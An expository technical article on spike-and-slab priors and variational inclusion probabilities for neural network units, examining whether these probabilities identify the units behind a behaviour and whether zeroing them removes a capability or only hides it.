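# Spike-and-slab inclusion probabilities for locating behaviours in neural networks, and whether pruning removes a capability or hides it

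## Units, spike-and-slab priors and the two questions

A spike-and-slab prior is a probability distribution that Bayesian statisticians use to decide which parts of a model to keep. It gives each part some chance of being exactly zero (the spike) and spreads the remaining probability over a wide range of other values (the slab). The analyst then uses data to calculate each part's *inclusion probability*, which is the probability that it is not zero. Statisticians developed the method for regression, where the parts are the coefficients of candidate explanatory variables. More recently, researchers have applied it to neural networks, mainly to make them smaller.

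Inclusion probabilities might also help developers understand or stop a behaviour in a network. High probabilities might mark the components responsible, and setting those components to zero might remove the behaviour permanently, but neither is a safe assumption.

### Units and the weights that feed them

A neural network is a long calculation divided among many small components. The simplest is a neuron. It takes the numbers x₁, …, xₖ that reach it from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one more number, the bias b, and passes the total through a fixed function ψ:

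h = ψ(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ)

Training adjusts the weights and biases but not ψ. Transformers, the networks used in today's language models, also contain attention heads, larger components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Neurons and heads are both *units*, meaning components that one can switch off as a whole.

A *behaviour* is what a network does on a stated set of inputs, scored by a stated measure. For subject-verb agreement, the inputs are sentence openings and the score is how strongly the model prefers the verb form that fits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control what a language model did on a standard test of this kind. They traced the neurons with gradients in an already trained model, without a spike-and-slab prior, so their result is only a reason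 to think that neurons are a sensible size of component to study.

A unit's incoming weights and bias form a natural group, to be kept or zeroed together. Setting one weight to zero removes only one input, but setting them all to zero makes the output ψ(b), where b is the bias, whatever the input. *Model Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks via Horseshoe Priors* (2017) points out that such a unit can pass only a constant to the rest of the network, and the next layer could absorb that constant into its own biases. If the bias is also zero, the output is ψ(0), which is 0 for the most common choice of ψ (keep positive numbers, replace negative ones with zero). A neuron with 512 inputs therefore has a group of 513 numbers.

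One can also group the weights that leave a unit, as *Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) does. A unit can be removed once all its incoming or all its outgoing connections are zero.

The people who build these groups usually care about speed. Scattered zeros save the computer little time because they leave the weight matrix the same size, whereas dropping a whole unit shrinks it. Jantre, Bhattacharya and Maiti (2021) give this reason for selecting units rather than single weights in *Layer Adaptive Node Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks*. The same grouping is useful for finding the source of a behaviour because it gives one probability per unit, and one can then switch off a unit to test it.

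### Prior, likelihood, posterior, Bayes factor

*A Conceptual Introduction to Bayesian Model Averaging* (Hinne, Gronau and colleagues, 2020) defines the four terms this argument mainly relies on. The *prior* is how plausible one considers each parameter value before seeing the data. The *likelihood* of a value is the probability it assigns to the observed data. The *posterior* is the plausibility of each value after seeing the data, calculated by multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that everything adds to one. A *Bayes factor* is how many times more probable the data are under one model than under another.

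The online textbook chapter *Bayesian model selection and averaging* simulates 100 observations from a distribution whose true mean is zero, then compares a model in which the mean is zero with one in which it is not. The sample average happens to be −0.16. With even prior odds, the probability that the mean differs from zero falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the Bayes factor in favour of a non-zero mean is 0.25/0.75, or about a third.

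This can happen even though a mean of −0.16 fits these observations better than a mean of zero. A Bayes factor uses each model's *marginal likelihood*, which is its likelihood averaged over every value it allowed beforehand. Most of the values the non-zero model allowed predict the observations badly, and they lower its average. A Bayesian comparison can therefore favour leaving a parameter out, even though adding one never makes the best achievable fit worse.

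### The spike and the slab

T. J. Mitchell and J. J. Beauchamp introduced the spike-and-slab prior in 1988 for choosing variables in linear regression, and Edward George and Robert McCulloch published an influential variant in 1993. *Bayesian Variable Selection with the Quasi-Posterior* (2026) credits both papers and still uses essentially the same construction. For a group of weights w, it amounts to tossing a biased coin:

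- with probability 1 − p, every number in w is exactly zero;
- with probability p, the numbers in w come from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a variance that the analyst sets.

The number p is the *prior inclusion probability*. The normal distribution is only one choice of slab. *Spike-and-slab shrinkage priors for structurally sparse Bayesian neural networks* (Jantre, Bhattacharya and Maiti, 2023) replaces the normal slab with two slabs that have heavier tails and more mass near zero, and reports smaller networks as a result.

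The choice of spike has varied too, and it changes what an inclusion probability means. The 1993 method used a narrow normal distribution as its spike instead of a point mass at zero, so "excluded" meant "small enough to ignore". In *Approaches for Bayesian Variable Selection*, George and McCulloch (1997) show how to set the widths of the spike and slab so that their densities cross at whatever size the analyst regards as negligible. With a spike of standard deviation 0.01 and a slab of standard deviation 1, they cross at about 0.03. A point mass has no such threshold. George and McCulloch note that under a point mass, any nonzero coefficient, however small, will enter the model once there are enough data. The inclusion probability then measures how well the data distinguish a coefficient from zero, not how large the coefficient is. Most of the work on network units uses the point mass, so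 a unit with inclusion probability 0.99 may still contribute very little.

Spike-and-slab priors were applied to groups of coefficients in regression before they were applied to groups of weights in neural networks. In *Bayesian Group Selection in Logistic Regression with Application to MRI Data Analysis*, Lee and Cao (2019) used a prior under which the coefficients in a group are all zero or all non-zero to predict Parkinson's disease from brain scans. Each group held the image points of one brain region, so the method selected whole regions rather than scattered points. For networks, Jantre and colleagues (2021) put a prior with a point mass and a normal slab on each unit's incoming weights and bias, with a separate prior inclusion probability for each layer.

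In a layered network, unlike in regression, turning off every unit in one layer stops any information from the input reaching the next. *Neural Feature Governance* (2026), which adopts the same group prior, therefore assumes that each hidden layer keeps at least one unit. A network with two hidden layers of ten units each still allows (2¹⁰ − 1)², or just over a million, combinations of units.

### The one-group case

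Take a network in which a single group is in doubt. Write K for the Bayes factor in favour of including it. Bayes' rule gives

inclusion probability = pK / (pK + 1 − p)

The prior odds of inclusion are p to 1 − p. The data multiply those odds by K, giving pK to 1 − p, so the inclusion probability is pK/(pK + 1 − p). With p = 0.1, K = 50 gives 5/(5 + 0.9), about 0.85, and K = 0.2 gives 0.02/(0.02 + 0.9), about 0.02. If the data are equally probable under inclusion and exclusion, K is 1 and the inclusion probability stays at p.

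| Bayes factor K | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

In the bottom row, the same evidence leaves a unit probably out or almost certainly in, depending on the prior inclusion probability chosen beforehand. The Bayes factor K also depends on the slab. In the textbook example, making the slab ten times as wide lowers K from about 0.33 to about 0.03 on the same observations, because the non-zero model then puts more of its probability on values far from the data. An inclusion probability is therefore hard to interpret if it is reported without its prior and slab.

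According to the textbook chapter, a parameter that is truly non-zero can still have a low inclusion probability if there are too few data to overcome the prior. A low value therefore needs to be compared with the prior inclusion probability, p. If p was 0.1 and a unit ends at 0.10, the data have provided no net evidence about whether to include it, whereas a fall from 0.5 to 0.10 is evidence against including it.

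When more than one group is in doubt, each combination of included and excluded groups is a separate model. Dance and Paige (2022), in *Fast and Scalable Spike and Slab Variable Selection in High-Dimensional Gaussian Processes*, write the inclusion probability of one part as a sum over all the models that contain it, divided by the sum over all models. In a two-variable example from the textbook chapter, the model with both variables has posterior probability 0.59, the model with only variable A has 0.39, and the models with only variable B and with neither have 0.01 each. Variable A's inclusion probability is therefore 0.59 + 0.39 = 0.98, and variable B's is 0.59 + 0.01 = 0.60. A network has far too many possible models to sum this way, so researchers approximate the sum, usually by variational fitting.

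### Pruning for compression and pruning for removal

In linear regression, a variable is irrelevant if its coefficient is zero. *Sparsity by Default* (Cai, 2026), a survey of variable selection in a more flexible family of models, observes that outside the linear case one must first define irrelevance. It counts an input as irrelevant if the function stays constant as that input varies, whatever values the other inputs take. Irrelevance is harder to define for units in a network. An input variable such as age or blood pressure exists before anyone fits a model, but training determines what a unit responds to, and it could have divided the same work among the units differently. A unit can be called needed only relative to a set of data and the other units available.

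This matters little for *pruning for compression*, which preserves a behaviour while zeroing the units it does not need. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) and nearly all the spike-and-slab work on networks are about this kind of pruning. The engineer drops the units with low inclusion probabilities and needs only to check that accuracy holds up.

Dropping units shows the engineer only that the network could do without them *given the units that stayed*. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) recounts two findings on attention heads. Michel and colleagues pruned up to half the heads in a model and kept accuracy close to the original. Voita and colleagues found that when they knocked out some heads, the remaining ones began to do the work of several. The first result doesn't show that half the heads had been idle. If two units carry the same information,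 the network can do without either one, so dropping one doesn't show whether it carried that information.

*Pruning for removal*, by contrast, aims to stop a behaviour by zeroing the units it needs. The data would be examples of the unwanted behaviour, such as correct answers to questions about picking locks, and the units to zero would be those with *high* inclusion probabilities. The choice of data matters because, if the probabilities were estimated from general text instead, a high one would mark a unit that the network needs for something, perhaps grammar.

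An inclusion probability compares networks with and without a unit, averaging over the values that all the other weights might take, but zeroing a unit in a trained network leaves the other weights unchanged. A unit can therefore have a low inclusion probability because other units could have performed its function, even if it is the one performing that function in the trained network.

### The two questions

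A *capability* here is the ability to produce a behaviour, whether or not the network currently produces it. Using inclusion probabilities to remove a capability raises two questions. The first is whether the probabilities identify the units that the behaviour depends on. The second is whether setting those units to zero removes the capability or only stops the network from showing it. The method can succeed on either question and fail on the other.

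No known study has used a spike-and-slab prior to select units in a language model, zeroed those units, retrained the model and checked what returned. Evidence on whether the right units are selected comes from theory, small Bayesian networks, and experiments that read or switch off units in trained models. Evidence on what remains after the units are zeroed comes from retraining experiments.

A cook might stop making a certain soup because the recipe card is in a drawer that has jammed. If someone frees the drawer, the cook can make the soup again without being taught anything about it. The capability was *hidden*, meaning that the kitchen still held it although it no longer showed. If instead the card has burned and the cook remembers none of the recipe, the capability is *absent*, and freeing drawers will not help. If a friend then teaches the recipe from scratch, the cook has *relearned*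 it.

When a researcher retrains a pruned network and the behaviour returns, the return alone doesn't show whether pruning had removed the capability or hidden it. *Recovery* is a neutral term for this return. Telling the two explanations apart requires looking at the retraining data. If the network gives lock-picking answers again after training on data that contained nothing about locks, it must have kept something, but if the data were full of lock-picking lessons, it might have relearned the subject.

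Quick recovery during retraining is weaker evidence than it seems that pruning only hid a capability. A pruned network keeps most of its general skills, which could help it relearn the capability quickly even if pruning had removed it. A fair comparison needs a model of similar general ability that never learned the capability, retrained on the same data.

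## How an inclusion probability is computed for each unit

Jantre and colleagues approximate the posterior with a simple family of distributions that has one adjustable inclusion probability per unit, which avoids summing over every combination of units. Training adjusts those probabilities and the weights together to bring the approximation as close to the true posterior as the family allows. At the best fit, each unit's inclusion probability follows from its prior inclusion probability, how much the unit helps to explain the data, and a penalty for the weights it uses.

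### The model

The group spike-and-slab prior described earlier gives each unit a separate random *indicator*, which is 1 if the unit is included and 0 if it is not. Jantre and colleagues set the variance of the normal slab, σ², to 1. Every unit in a hidden layer has the same prior inclusion probability, p. In the output layer p is 1, because the network always has to produce an answer.

Excluding a unit sets its input to zero, so its output depends on the activation function. The regression tests used the sigmoid function, which turns zero into 0.5, so an excluded unit sends a constant 0.5 to the next layer. The image classification tests used swish, which leaves zero unchanged. The researchers avoided the more common ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because switching off units with more than about a hundred inputs disrupted the training of ReLU networks.

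They take p from a formula that comes out of their consistency theorem:

p = (1/N) · exp(−c(k + 1)v)

Here N is the number of units in the layer, k is the number of inputs to each unit, v grows with the depth of the network and the amount of data, and c is a constant that the analyst picks. The exponential is never more than 1, so the prior expected number of included units per layer is at most one. Jantre and colleagues choose c so that p stays above 10⁻⁵⁰, since a smaller value might remove every unit in a layer. In their 2023 paper, they set c to 10⁻⁹, which makes the exponential almost 1 and gives each unit in a layer of 400 a prior of about 1/400. *Neural Feature Governance* reports similar values, 0.005 and 0.003, for the original method on the standard set of handwritten digits.

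### The approximate posterior

The approximating distribution has the same form as the prior, with separate parameters for every unit. Unit j is on with probability γⱼ. When it is on, its i-th incoming weight is normally distributed with mean mᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ. Fitting the model means finding good values for all the γ, m and s. A digit classifier with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 400 units each and ten outputs has 478,410 weights and biases, so there are nearly a million values to fit, of which 800 are inclusion probabilities.

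The approximation treats the units as independent, so it is called a *mean-field approximation*. *Group Spike and Slab Variational Bayes* (Komodromos, Ray and colleagues, 2023) notes that, in regression with M groups, this replaces the probabilities of 2ᴹ possible models with M inclusion probabilities and loses the information about whether two groups are selected together. Suppose that, under the true posterior, a network needs exactly one of two units, and each is equally likely to be the one. Two independent probabilities of 0.5 would give a probability of 0.25 to needing neither unit and 0.25 to needing both, although both cases have zero probability under the true posterior.

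The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average, under the approximation, of the log of the ratio of the approximation's probability to the true posterior's. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. Nobody can calculate it directly here, because the true posterior contains the same intractable sum over models. But the log marginal likelihood is fixed and equals the divergence plus a second quantity that can be estimated, so raising the second quantity lowers the divergence by the same amount. Since the divergence is never negative, the second quantity never exceeds the log marginal likelihood, which is why statisticians call this quantity the *evidence lower bound*.

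For this model the bound is

F − Σ Dⱼ − Σ γⱼCⱼ

where the sums run over units and

- F is the expected log-likelihood, meaning the log-probability of the data averaged over networks drawn from the approximation;
- Dⱼ = γⱼ ln(γⱼ/p) + (1 − γⱼ) ln((1 − γⱼ)/(1 − p)), a penalty for moving the inclusion probability away from its prior;
- Cⱼ = ½ Σᵢ [(sᵢ² + mᵢ²)/σ² − 1 − ln(sᵢ²/σ²)], the cost of the slab.

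All three are measured in *nats*, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. An increase of one nat in log-likelihood means the data are e (about 2.7) times as probable.

The slab term is the divergence between the fitted distribution of a unit's weights and the slab. A weight whose fitted distribution is still the slab itself adds nothing. A weight whose fitted distribution is centred on zero and a tenth as wide as the slab adds about 1.8 nats. If all 513 parameters of a neuron with 512 inputs (the weights and a bias) are fitted that narrowly, the total is about 930 nats. The term is multiplied by γⱼ because an excluded unit's weights are zero under both the prior and the approximation, so they add no divergence.

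### Training through on/off choices

Gradient descent needs to know how the bound responds to a small change in γ. An indicator that is either 0 or 1 doesn't provide this, because it either jumps or stays where it was. Jantre and colleagues use a standard remedy, the *Gumbel-softmax relaxation*, which pairs each indicator with a smooth stand-in. For each unit the computer draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculates

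η = ln(γ/(1 − γ)) + ln(u/(1 − u))

soft indicator = 1/(1 + exp(−η/τ))

The ordinary indicator is 1 when η is positive, which happens with probability exactly γ. The temperature τ, which they set to 0.5, controls how closely the soft indicator resembles an on/off switch. When γ = 0.8, a draw of u = 0.3 gives η = 0.54, so the unit is on and its soft indicator is 0.75. A draw of u = 0.1 gives η = −0.81, so the unit is off and its soft indicator is 0.16. At a temperature of 0.1, the first soft indicator would be above 0.99. Lower temperatures bring the soft indicator closer to the ordinary one but make the gradients more erratic.

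Each training step scores the network using the hard indicators, so an excluded unit is completely absent, but calculates the gradient as though it had used the soft ones. The gradient therefore belongs to a slightly different function from the score. *Neural Feature Governance* uses soft indicators for both, to stop units dropping out before training ends. This removes the mismatch, but a soft indicator is never exactly 0, so the network being trained always contains every unit at some strength, whereas the inclusion probability is supposed to compare networks with and without the unit.

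Jantre and colleagues start every γ close to 1, so that training begins with the whole network, and every s at about 0.0025. By the formula for the slab penalty, each weight initially adds about 5.5 nats, and a first-layer unit in the digit classifier, with 785 incoming numbers, adds about 4,300. If the optimiser set γ to its best value immediately, it would remove any unit that was not yet contributing that much. Gradient steps avoid this by changing γ, m and s gradually and together. *Neural Feature Governance* describes a further precaution from the original code, which is to multiply both penalties by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 over the first 400 of 1,200 passes through the data. When that factor is 0.1, the data count ten times as much relative to the penalties as they do at the end.

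### The log-odds of one unit

Now hold everything fixed except one unit's inclusion probability, γ. Let G be the expected log-likelihood with the unit on minus the expected log-likelihood with it off, averaging over the approximate distribution of all the other units and weights. F then contains γ only through the term γG, so the part of the bound that depends on γ is

γG − γ ln(γ/p) − (1 − γ) ln((1 − γ)/(1 − p)) − γC

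Its slope with respect to γ is G − C − ln(γ/(1 − γ)) + ln(p/(1 − p)). At the maximum the slope is zero, which gives

**ln(γ/(1 − γ)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + G − C**

The log-odds of inclusion equal the prior log-odds plus the expected gain in log-likelihood, minus the penalty for using the slab. *Spike and slab variational Bayes for high dimensional logistic regression* (2020) reaches the same result for single coefficients. *A Variational Spike-and-Slab Approach for Group Variable Selection* (2023) gives the corresponding terms for a group.

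A prior inclusion probability of 0.01 has log-odds of −4.6. If the unit raises the expected log-likelihood by 12 nats and the slab penalty is 5 nats, the log-odds become −4.6 + 12 − 5 = 2.4, and the inclusion probability is 0.92. If the gain is only 7 nats, the log-odds are −2.6 and the probability is 0.07.

In a large group of weights, the width of the slab can matter more than the prior inclusion probability p, even though p appears to control sparsity. Lowering p from 0.01 to 0.0001 subtracts another 4.6 nats from the log-odds of inclusion. For a single regression coefficient, that could decide whether it is included, but for a neuron with hundreds of incoming weights it may be trivial compared with a slab penalty of hundreds of nats. Even the floor of 10⁻⁵⁰ amounts to only 115 nats, or 0.002 nats per image over 60,000 training images.

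If including a unit neither helps nor hurts, γ stays at p. Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues (2026) found this for single weights in *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes*. Some pixels at the edges of the digit images are blank throughout the training set, so the data contain no information about the weights attached to them. Those weights kept their prior distribution, under which 5% were non-zero.

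Because G depends on the other units, solving the formula once for each unit is not enough. In regression, *Variational Bayes for high-dimensional linear regression with sparse priors* (2019) updates each coefficient in turn while holding the rest fixed, and repeats until the inclusion probabilities settle. Komodromos and colleagues do this for groups, starting every inclusion probability at 0.5. They warn that the procedure is sensitive to its starting values and may not find the best overall solution. In a network, gradient training replaces these repeated updates. If it settles at a maximum of the bound, every γ strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies the formula, apart from the error that the soft indicators introduce.

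### Other slabs

The slab penalty also explains why one might want a slab other than the normal. Suppose a unit's weights are around 0.1 in size, with a fitted standard deviation of 0.05. The penalty per weight is 2.5 nats under a slab with standard deviation 1, but 0.8 under one with standard deviation 0.1. For a unit with 100 inputs, the totals are roughly 250 and 80 nats, so a unit that works well with small weights might be kept under the narrow slab and removed under the wide one.

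In 2023, Jantre and colleagues let the data influence the slab's width. In both of their new slabs, each unit has its own random width, and the slab is normal once that width is known. Another reason they give for the change is that a fixed normal slab combined with a mean-field approximation exaggerates the uncertainty of the network's predictions.

In the *group lasso* slab, the variance of a unit's weights is drawn from a gamma distribution. Averaging over that variance gives a density that falls exponentially with the overall length of the unit's weight vector, so the slab favours small weights but penalises large ones less severely than a normal density does. Komodromos and colleagues use the same form of slab in regression, but specify the exponential density directly.

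In the *group horseshoe* slab, the width is the product of two random numbers, one for the unit and one for the whole network. Both come from a half-Cauchy distribution, which puts a lot of probability near zero but also allows very large values. Without a cap on the width, this slab would shrink weak units hard and leave strong ones almost unchanged. Jantre and colleagues found that version numerically unstable, so they added a cap. They set both the cap and the base variance to 1, which means the slab can be much narrower than the normal slab it replaced, but never wider. The fit also approximates the random widths, using another set of independent distributions.

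### How far the approximation is from the exact answer

When only one group is in doubt, the exact log-odds are the prior log-odds plus ln K, where K is the Bayes factor. The variational method replaces ln K with G − C, which is smaller by the divergence between the fitted distribution of the weights and their true posterior given that the unit is on. Because a divergence is never negative, a variational inclusion probability in this simple case is never higher than the exact one. If two weights in a group have a correlation of 0.9 in the true posterior, treating them as independent lowers G − C by about 0.8 nats, enough to cut the odds of inclusion by more than half. Shortfalls like this can add up across a large group. Komodromos and colleagues therefore also fitted a version that allows correlations inside a group, and in simulations it recovered groups about as well as a long sampling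 run did.

When many units are in doubt, there is no such guarantee, because an error in one unit's probability changes the gain of the others. Arnstad and colleagues compared a mean-field fit with a method that samples from the posterior instead of approximating it with a formula, and their results suggest that the bias still tends towards exclusion. Their sampler moves every weight continuously. When a weight reaches zero, it stays there for a random time before moving again, and this time is shorter on average if the weight's prior inclusion probability is high. The share of the run that a weight spends away from zero estimates its inclusion probability.

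On a small network for predicting house prices, with a prior inclusion probability of 0.3, two versions of the sampler set 64% and 67% of the weights to zero. Under the same prior, the mean-field fit set 86% to zero and predicted worse, with a test error of 3.27 against 2.98 and 2.97 for the samplers. On a larger network, the gap in sparsity was similar and the gap in error was wider. The samplers are an imperfect reference, because one failed to converge on the larger network and the other mixed slowly. But on the small network they mostly converged and gave similar results, so the mean-field approximation probably caused most of the extra zeros there.

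Sampling takes a lot of computation, though. Without the spike, the more reliable of the two samplers needed roughly 20 to 50 times as many gradient calculations as a standard sampler to get equally precise results, and the standard sampler is already too slow for large networks. The method also works on single weights, and Arnstad and colleagues mention freezing whole units only as future work, so the variational fit remains the practical choice for units.

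### Evidence is not size of effect

A unit with a high inclusion probability may still contribute very little, because G in the log-odds formula is a total over all the examples. A tiny effect can produce a large G if there are enough examples.

Suppose the network's weights are fixed, so there is no slab penalty, and the prior is 0.01. A unit raises the log-probability of the observed output by 0.01 nats per example, enough to lift a probability from 0.500 to 0.505. Although this effect stays the same for every example, the inclusion probability grows with the number of examples. It is 0.03 after 100 examples, when the total gain is 1 nat, and reaches one half after 460 and 0.996 after 1,000.

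A second unit might have a large effect but little data, raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.04 to 0.80 on the only example available. The gain would be 3 nats and the inclusion probability 0.17. Anyone choosing units by inclusion probability would pick the first unit and leave the second, although switching off the second would do far more damage on that example.

Two units can also have the same inclusion probability for different reasons. Suppose 10 of 1,000 questions are about picking locks. One unit adds 0.01 nats on every question, and another adds 1 nat on each of the 10 lock-picking questions and nothing on the rest. Both add 10 nats in total, so both have an inclusion probability of 0.996, but only the second is specific to lock picking. To tell them apart, one has to look at the gain on each kind of question or fit the model on lock-picking questions alone, where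 the second unit still adds 10 nats and the first adds only 0.1.

The likelihood also assumes that the examples are independent given the network's parameters. Researchers often build tests of a language model's behaviour from templates, so this assumption can fail badly. If a test includes ten slightly different wordings of each of 100 questions, the formula treats them as 1,000 independent examples, and the first unit's probability rises from 0.03 to 0.996 even though the extra wordings add almost no information.

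In a well-behaved model, ten times as much data narrows the uncertainty in each fitted weight by a factor of about three. This adds 1.15 nats per weight to the slab penalty, while the gain from including the unit grows tenfold. With enough data, the gain from a small but real contribution will therefore exceed the penalty. Free weights increase the amount of data needed, and a unit with many inputs may need a very large dataset. Reporting the average gain per example next to each inclusion probability would show both how certain the inference is and how much the unit contributes.

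### What the prior can be attached to

So far, the data have been a training set, and the weights have been free to take any values that fit it. The same mathematics can also be applied to an already trained network in two ways, and the resulting inclusion probabilities measure different things.

| What the model explains | What is free to vary | Question for each unit |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | All the network's weights | Would a network that explains these data include this unit? |
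| A property of the input, predicted from recorded activations | The coefficients of a separate regression | Does this unit's activity help predict the property, given the other units' activity? |
| The behaviour of a frozen network | A gate on each unit, 0 or 1 | Does this network, with its present weights, need this unit's output for the behaviour? |

With *training data and free weights*, the inclusion probability describes networks that one could build rather than a particular trained network. This makes it hard to single out specific units, because swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. All the units in a layer also have the same prior, so the exact posterior must give them the same inclusion probability. A fitted model gives them different values only because it settles on one of many equivalent arrangements. Its probabilities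 can indicate how many units the task needs, but which units get high probabilities depends on where training started.

This version is somewhat relevant to retraining, because retraining also lets the weights change. If a behaviour is easy to explain without a certain unit, other units could probably learn to take over after that unit is removed. But the inclusion probability doesn't measure how quickly they would do so from the remaining weights.

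For *a property read from activations*, the researcher runs a trained network on labelled inputs, such as sentences in the past or present tense, and records each unit's activation. A regression with a spike-and-slab prior on its coefficients then predicts the label from those activations. The units are the explanatory variables, as in the method's original use, and each coefficient belongs to one fixed unit. This is a form of probing. A high inclusion probability means that the unit carries information about tense that the other selected units do not provide, though the network itself may never use that information.

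For *a frozen network's behaviour*, a gate multiplies each unit's output. There is no slab, because an included unit keeps its existing weights. The likelihood depends on how well the gated network reproduces the behaviour. This is the closest of the three to pruning for removal, because closing a gate zeroes the unit's output.

A regression on activations and a model with gates can give the same unit different inclusion probabilities. Suppose units A and B always have the same activation, but only A affects the next layer. In the regression, both units predict the property equally well, so each ends with a probability near 0.5 if the property is clearly predictable and the prior is low. With gates, closing A damages the behaviour and closing B changes nothing, so A's probability rises towards 1, while B's stays at its prior however many examples the researcher adds.

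Even when the questions have the same answer, the inclusion probabilities are not on a common scale. With a gain of 12 nats and a prior of 0.01, a gate has an inclusion probability of 0.999 because it has no slab penalty. With the same gain and prior, a regression coefficient that the data determine to a tenth of its slab's width has a penalty of about 2 nats and a probability of 0.996. A neuron with 513 free incoming parameters, each determined equally well, has a penalty of about 930 nats, so its probability is practically zero.

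## What theory says about whether the right units are found

With enough data, a fitted network could predict almost perfectly while its inclusion probabilities pointed to the wrong units. Statisticians have proved that spike-and-slab networks can learn the right function. They have also proved that inclusion probabilities can recover the right connections, but only by assuming, in effect, that there is just one way to build the function. When units are redundant, each can also have a low inclusion probability even though the behaviour clearly needs one of them.

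### Guarantees about the function

Jantre and colleagues prove their theorem for regression. They assume that the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the noise is normal with variance 1, and that the activation function never enlarges a difference between two of its inputs. They measure a network's error by the *Hellinger distance* between its output distribution and the true one. This distance is 0 when the distributions agree and 1 when they do not overlap. It is about 0.63 if the network's predictions are wrong by 2 everywhere, and about 0.04 if they are wrong by 0.1.

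The theorem states that, as the data grow, the fitted distribution puts almost all its probability on networks within a shrinking distance of the true function. This requires that both roughly the number of weights feeding the active units divided by the number of observations, and the error of the best network with that many active units, go to zero. Keeping more units raises this ratio and lowers the error, so the theorem is useful only if a fairly small network can approximate the true function well.

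This covers the mean-field approximation, which people compute in practice, as well as the exact posterior. But it assumes that training finds the best approximation of that form, and gradient descent may not.

The theorem is about the network's output, although the paper describes the result as consistency of node selection. A unit with an outgoing weight of 2 contributes as much to the output as two copies of that unit with outgoing weights of 1. If the network with the single unit is at distance zero from the truth, so is the network with the two copies, and the theorem holds whichever one the fit produces.

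*Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2025) proves a newer result of the same kind for the exact posterior, with a spike-and-slab prior on single weights. The error shrinks like n^(−s/(2s+1)), apart from a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of data points and s measures how smooth the true function is. With s = 1, a thousand times as much data cuts the error about tenfold. Even a faster rate would not show which units produce the function.

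### Guarantees about the connections

Sun, Song and Liang (2021), in *Consistent Sparse Deep Learning*, prove a result much closer to what is needed here. They give every weight and bias, which they call connections, its own inclusion probability. Their spike is a very narrow normal distribution instead of a point mass. They define the *true network* as the one with the fewest connections that approximates the true function to within a tolerance that shrinks as the amount of data grows.

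Under these conditions, the inclusion probability goes to 1 for every connection in the true network and to 0 for every other connection. Keeping the connections whose inclusion probability is above one half therefore recovers the true network with probability tending to 1. The needed units can be identified from the connections kept, since a unit matters only if included connections lead into it and out of it.

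Some of the conditions are fairly mild. The inputs must be bounded, the activation function must meet the same requirement as before, and the weights may grow no faster than a power of n, the number of observations. The true network must also be sparse, with at most about n/log n connections. The prior must favour sparsity so strongly that the number of connections it expects in the whole network tends to zero.

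*Relabelling* is also a problem. Swapping two units in a layer doesn't change the output, so the exact posterior gives them equal inclusion probabilities. With tanh, the output also stays the same if the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all flipped. With ReLU, it stays the same if a unit's incoming weights and bias are doubled and its outgoing weights are halved. A layer of ten tanh units can be rearranged in 10! × 2¹⁰ ways, or about 3.7 billion, without changing the function.

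Sun and colleagues deal with this by converting every network to a standard arrangement before counting its connections. One might, for example, sort the units in each layer by bias. An inclusion probability then applies to a place in the standard arrangement, such as the unit with the third-largest bias, rather than to whichever unit happened to occupy that place during training.

The result depends mainly on a condition about structural difference. It requires that, with enough data, any network that the posterior favours and that gives nearly the same outputs as the true network also has the same connections, after conversion to the standard arrangement. Sun and colleagues assume this condition rather than deriving it from the others.

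Finding the right units can fail in a very small network. Take one input x between 0 and 1, followed by two ReLU units in a chain, and suppose the true function is zero up to x = 0.5 and equals x − 0.5 above that. Either unit can subtract 0.5 while the other passes its input on. The two resulting networks each have three weights and one bias, and they give the same output for every x, but no swap, sign change or rescaling turns one into the other. More data can't determine which unit has the bias, so the inclusion probabilities of the two biases can't go to 1 and 0. If the behaviour of interest is "respond only above 0.5", the data can't show which unit produces it.

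Later work relies on the result but does not make this condition easier to check. *SelectPFN* (2026), which trains a network to output inclusion probabilities directly, lists sparse deep networks among the models for which correct selection is known. *Sparse Bayesian Deep Functional Learning with Structured Region Selection* (2026) invokes the same requirement, that models close to the truth must share its structure. To get a guarantee about the sizes of the weights, Sun, Xiong and Liang (2021), in *Sparse Deep Learning*, must also assume that the weights are close to the true ones whenever the outputs are.

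Sun and colleagues prove that their method finds the input variables used by the true network, but these need not be the ones that the true function depends on. They describe finding the extra assumptions that would guarantee that the two sets match as an open problem, although the method found all the relevant inputs in their simulation.

### From the theorem to a trained network

To avoid a long sampling run, Sun and colleagues train a network in the ordinary way and calculate each inclusion probability from the trained weight. The formula compares the heights of the slab and the spike at that weight, each multiplied by its prior probability. For a given prior, the inclusion probability depends only on the size of the weight. With a spike of standard deviation 0.01, a slab of standard deviation 1 and a prior inclusion probability of 0.01, every connection whose weight is larger than about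 0.043 in absolute value has an inclusion probability above one half. The procedure therefore amounts to training with a particular penalty and then removing the small weights.

This shortcut provably agrees with the exact inclusion probability up to an error of order r⁴/n, where r is the number of connections in the true network. If r is 1,000, r⁴ is a trillion, so the bound is of little use for even a moderately sized network unless the constant in the error term is tiny. The shortcut may work better than its bound, but the theorem doesn't justify trusting it in a language model.

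A more basic difficulty is that the theorem is about the smallest network that computes a function, and a trained language model is not that network. A regression on recorded activations, or gates on a frozen network, would avoid this difficulty and the problem of relabelling, but not redundancy.

### The median probability rule

To prune a network, we have to turn the inclusion probabilities into a list of units to keep. The usual way is the *median probability rule*, which keeps every unit with an inclusion probability of at least one half. *Optimal Predictive Model Selection* (Barbieri and Berger, 2004) introduced the rule for linear regression. Barbieri and Berger had set out to show that the single most probable model predicts best, but the theorems they could prove were about the median rule.

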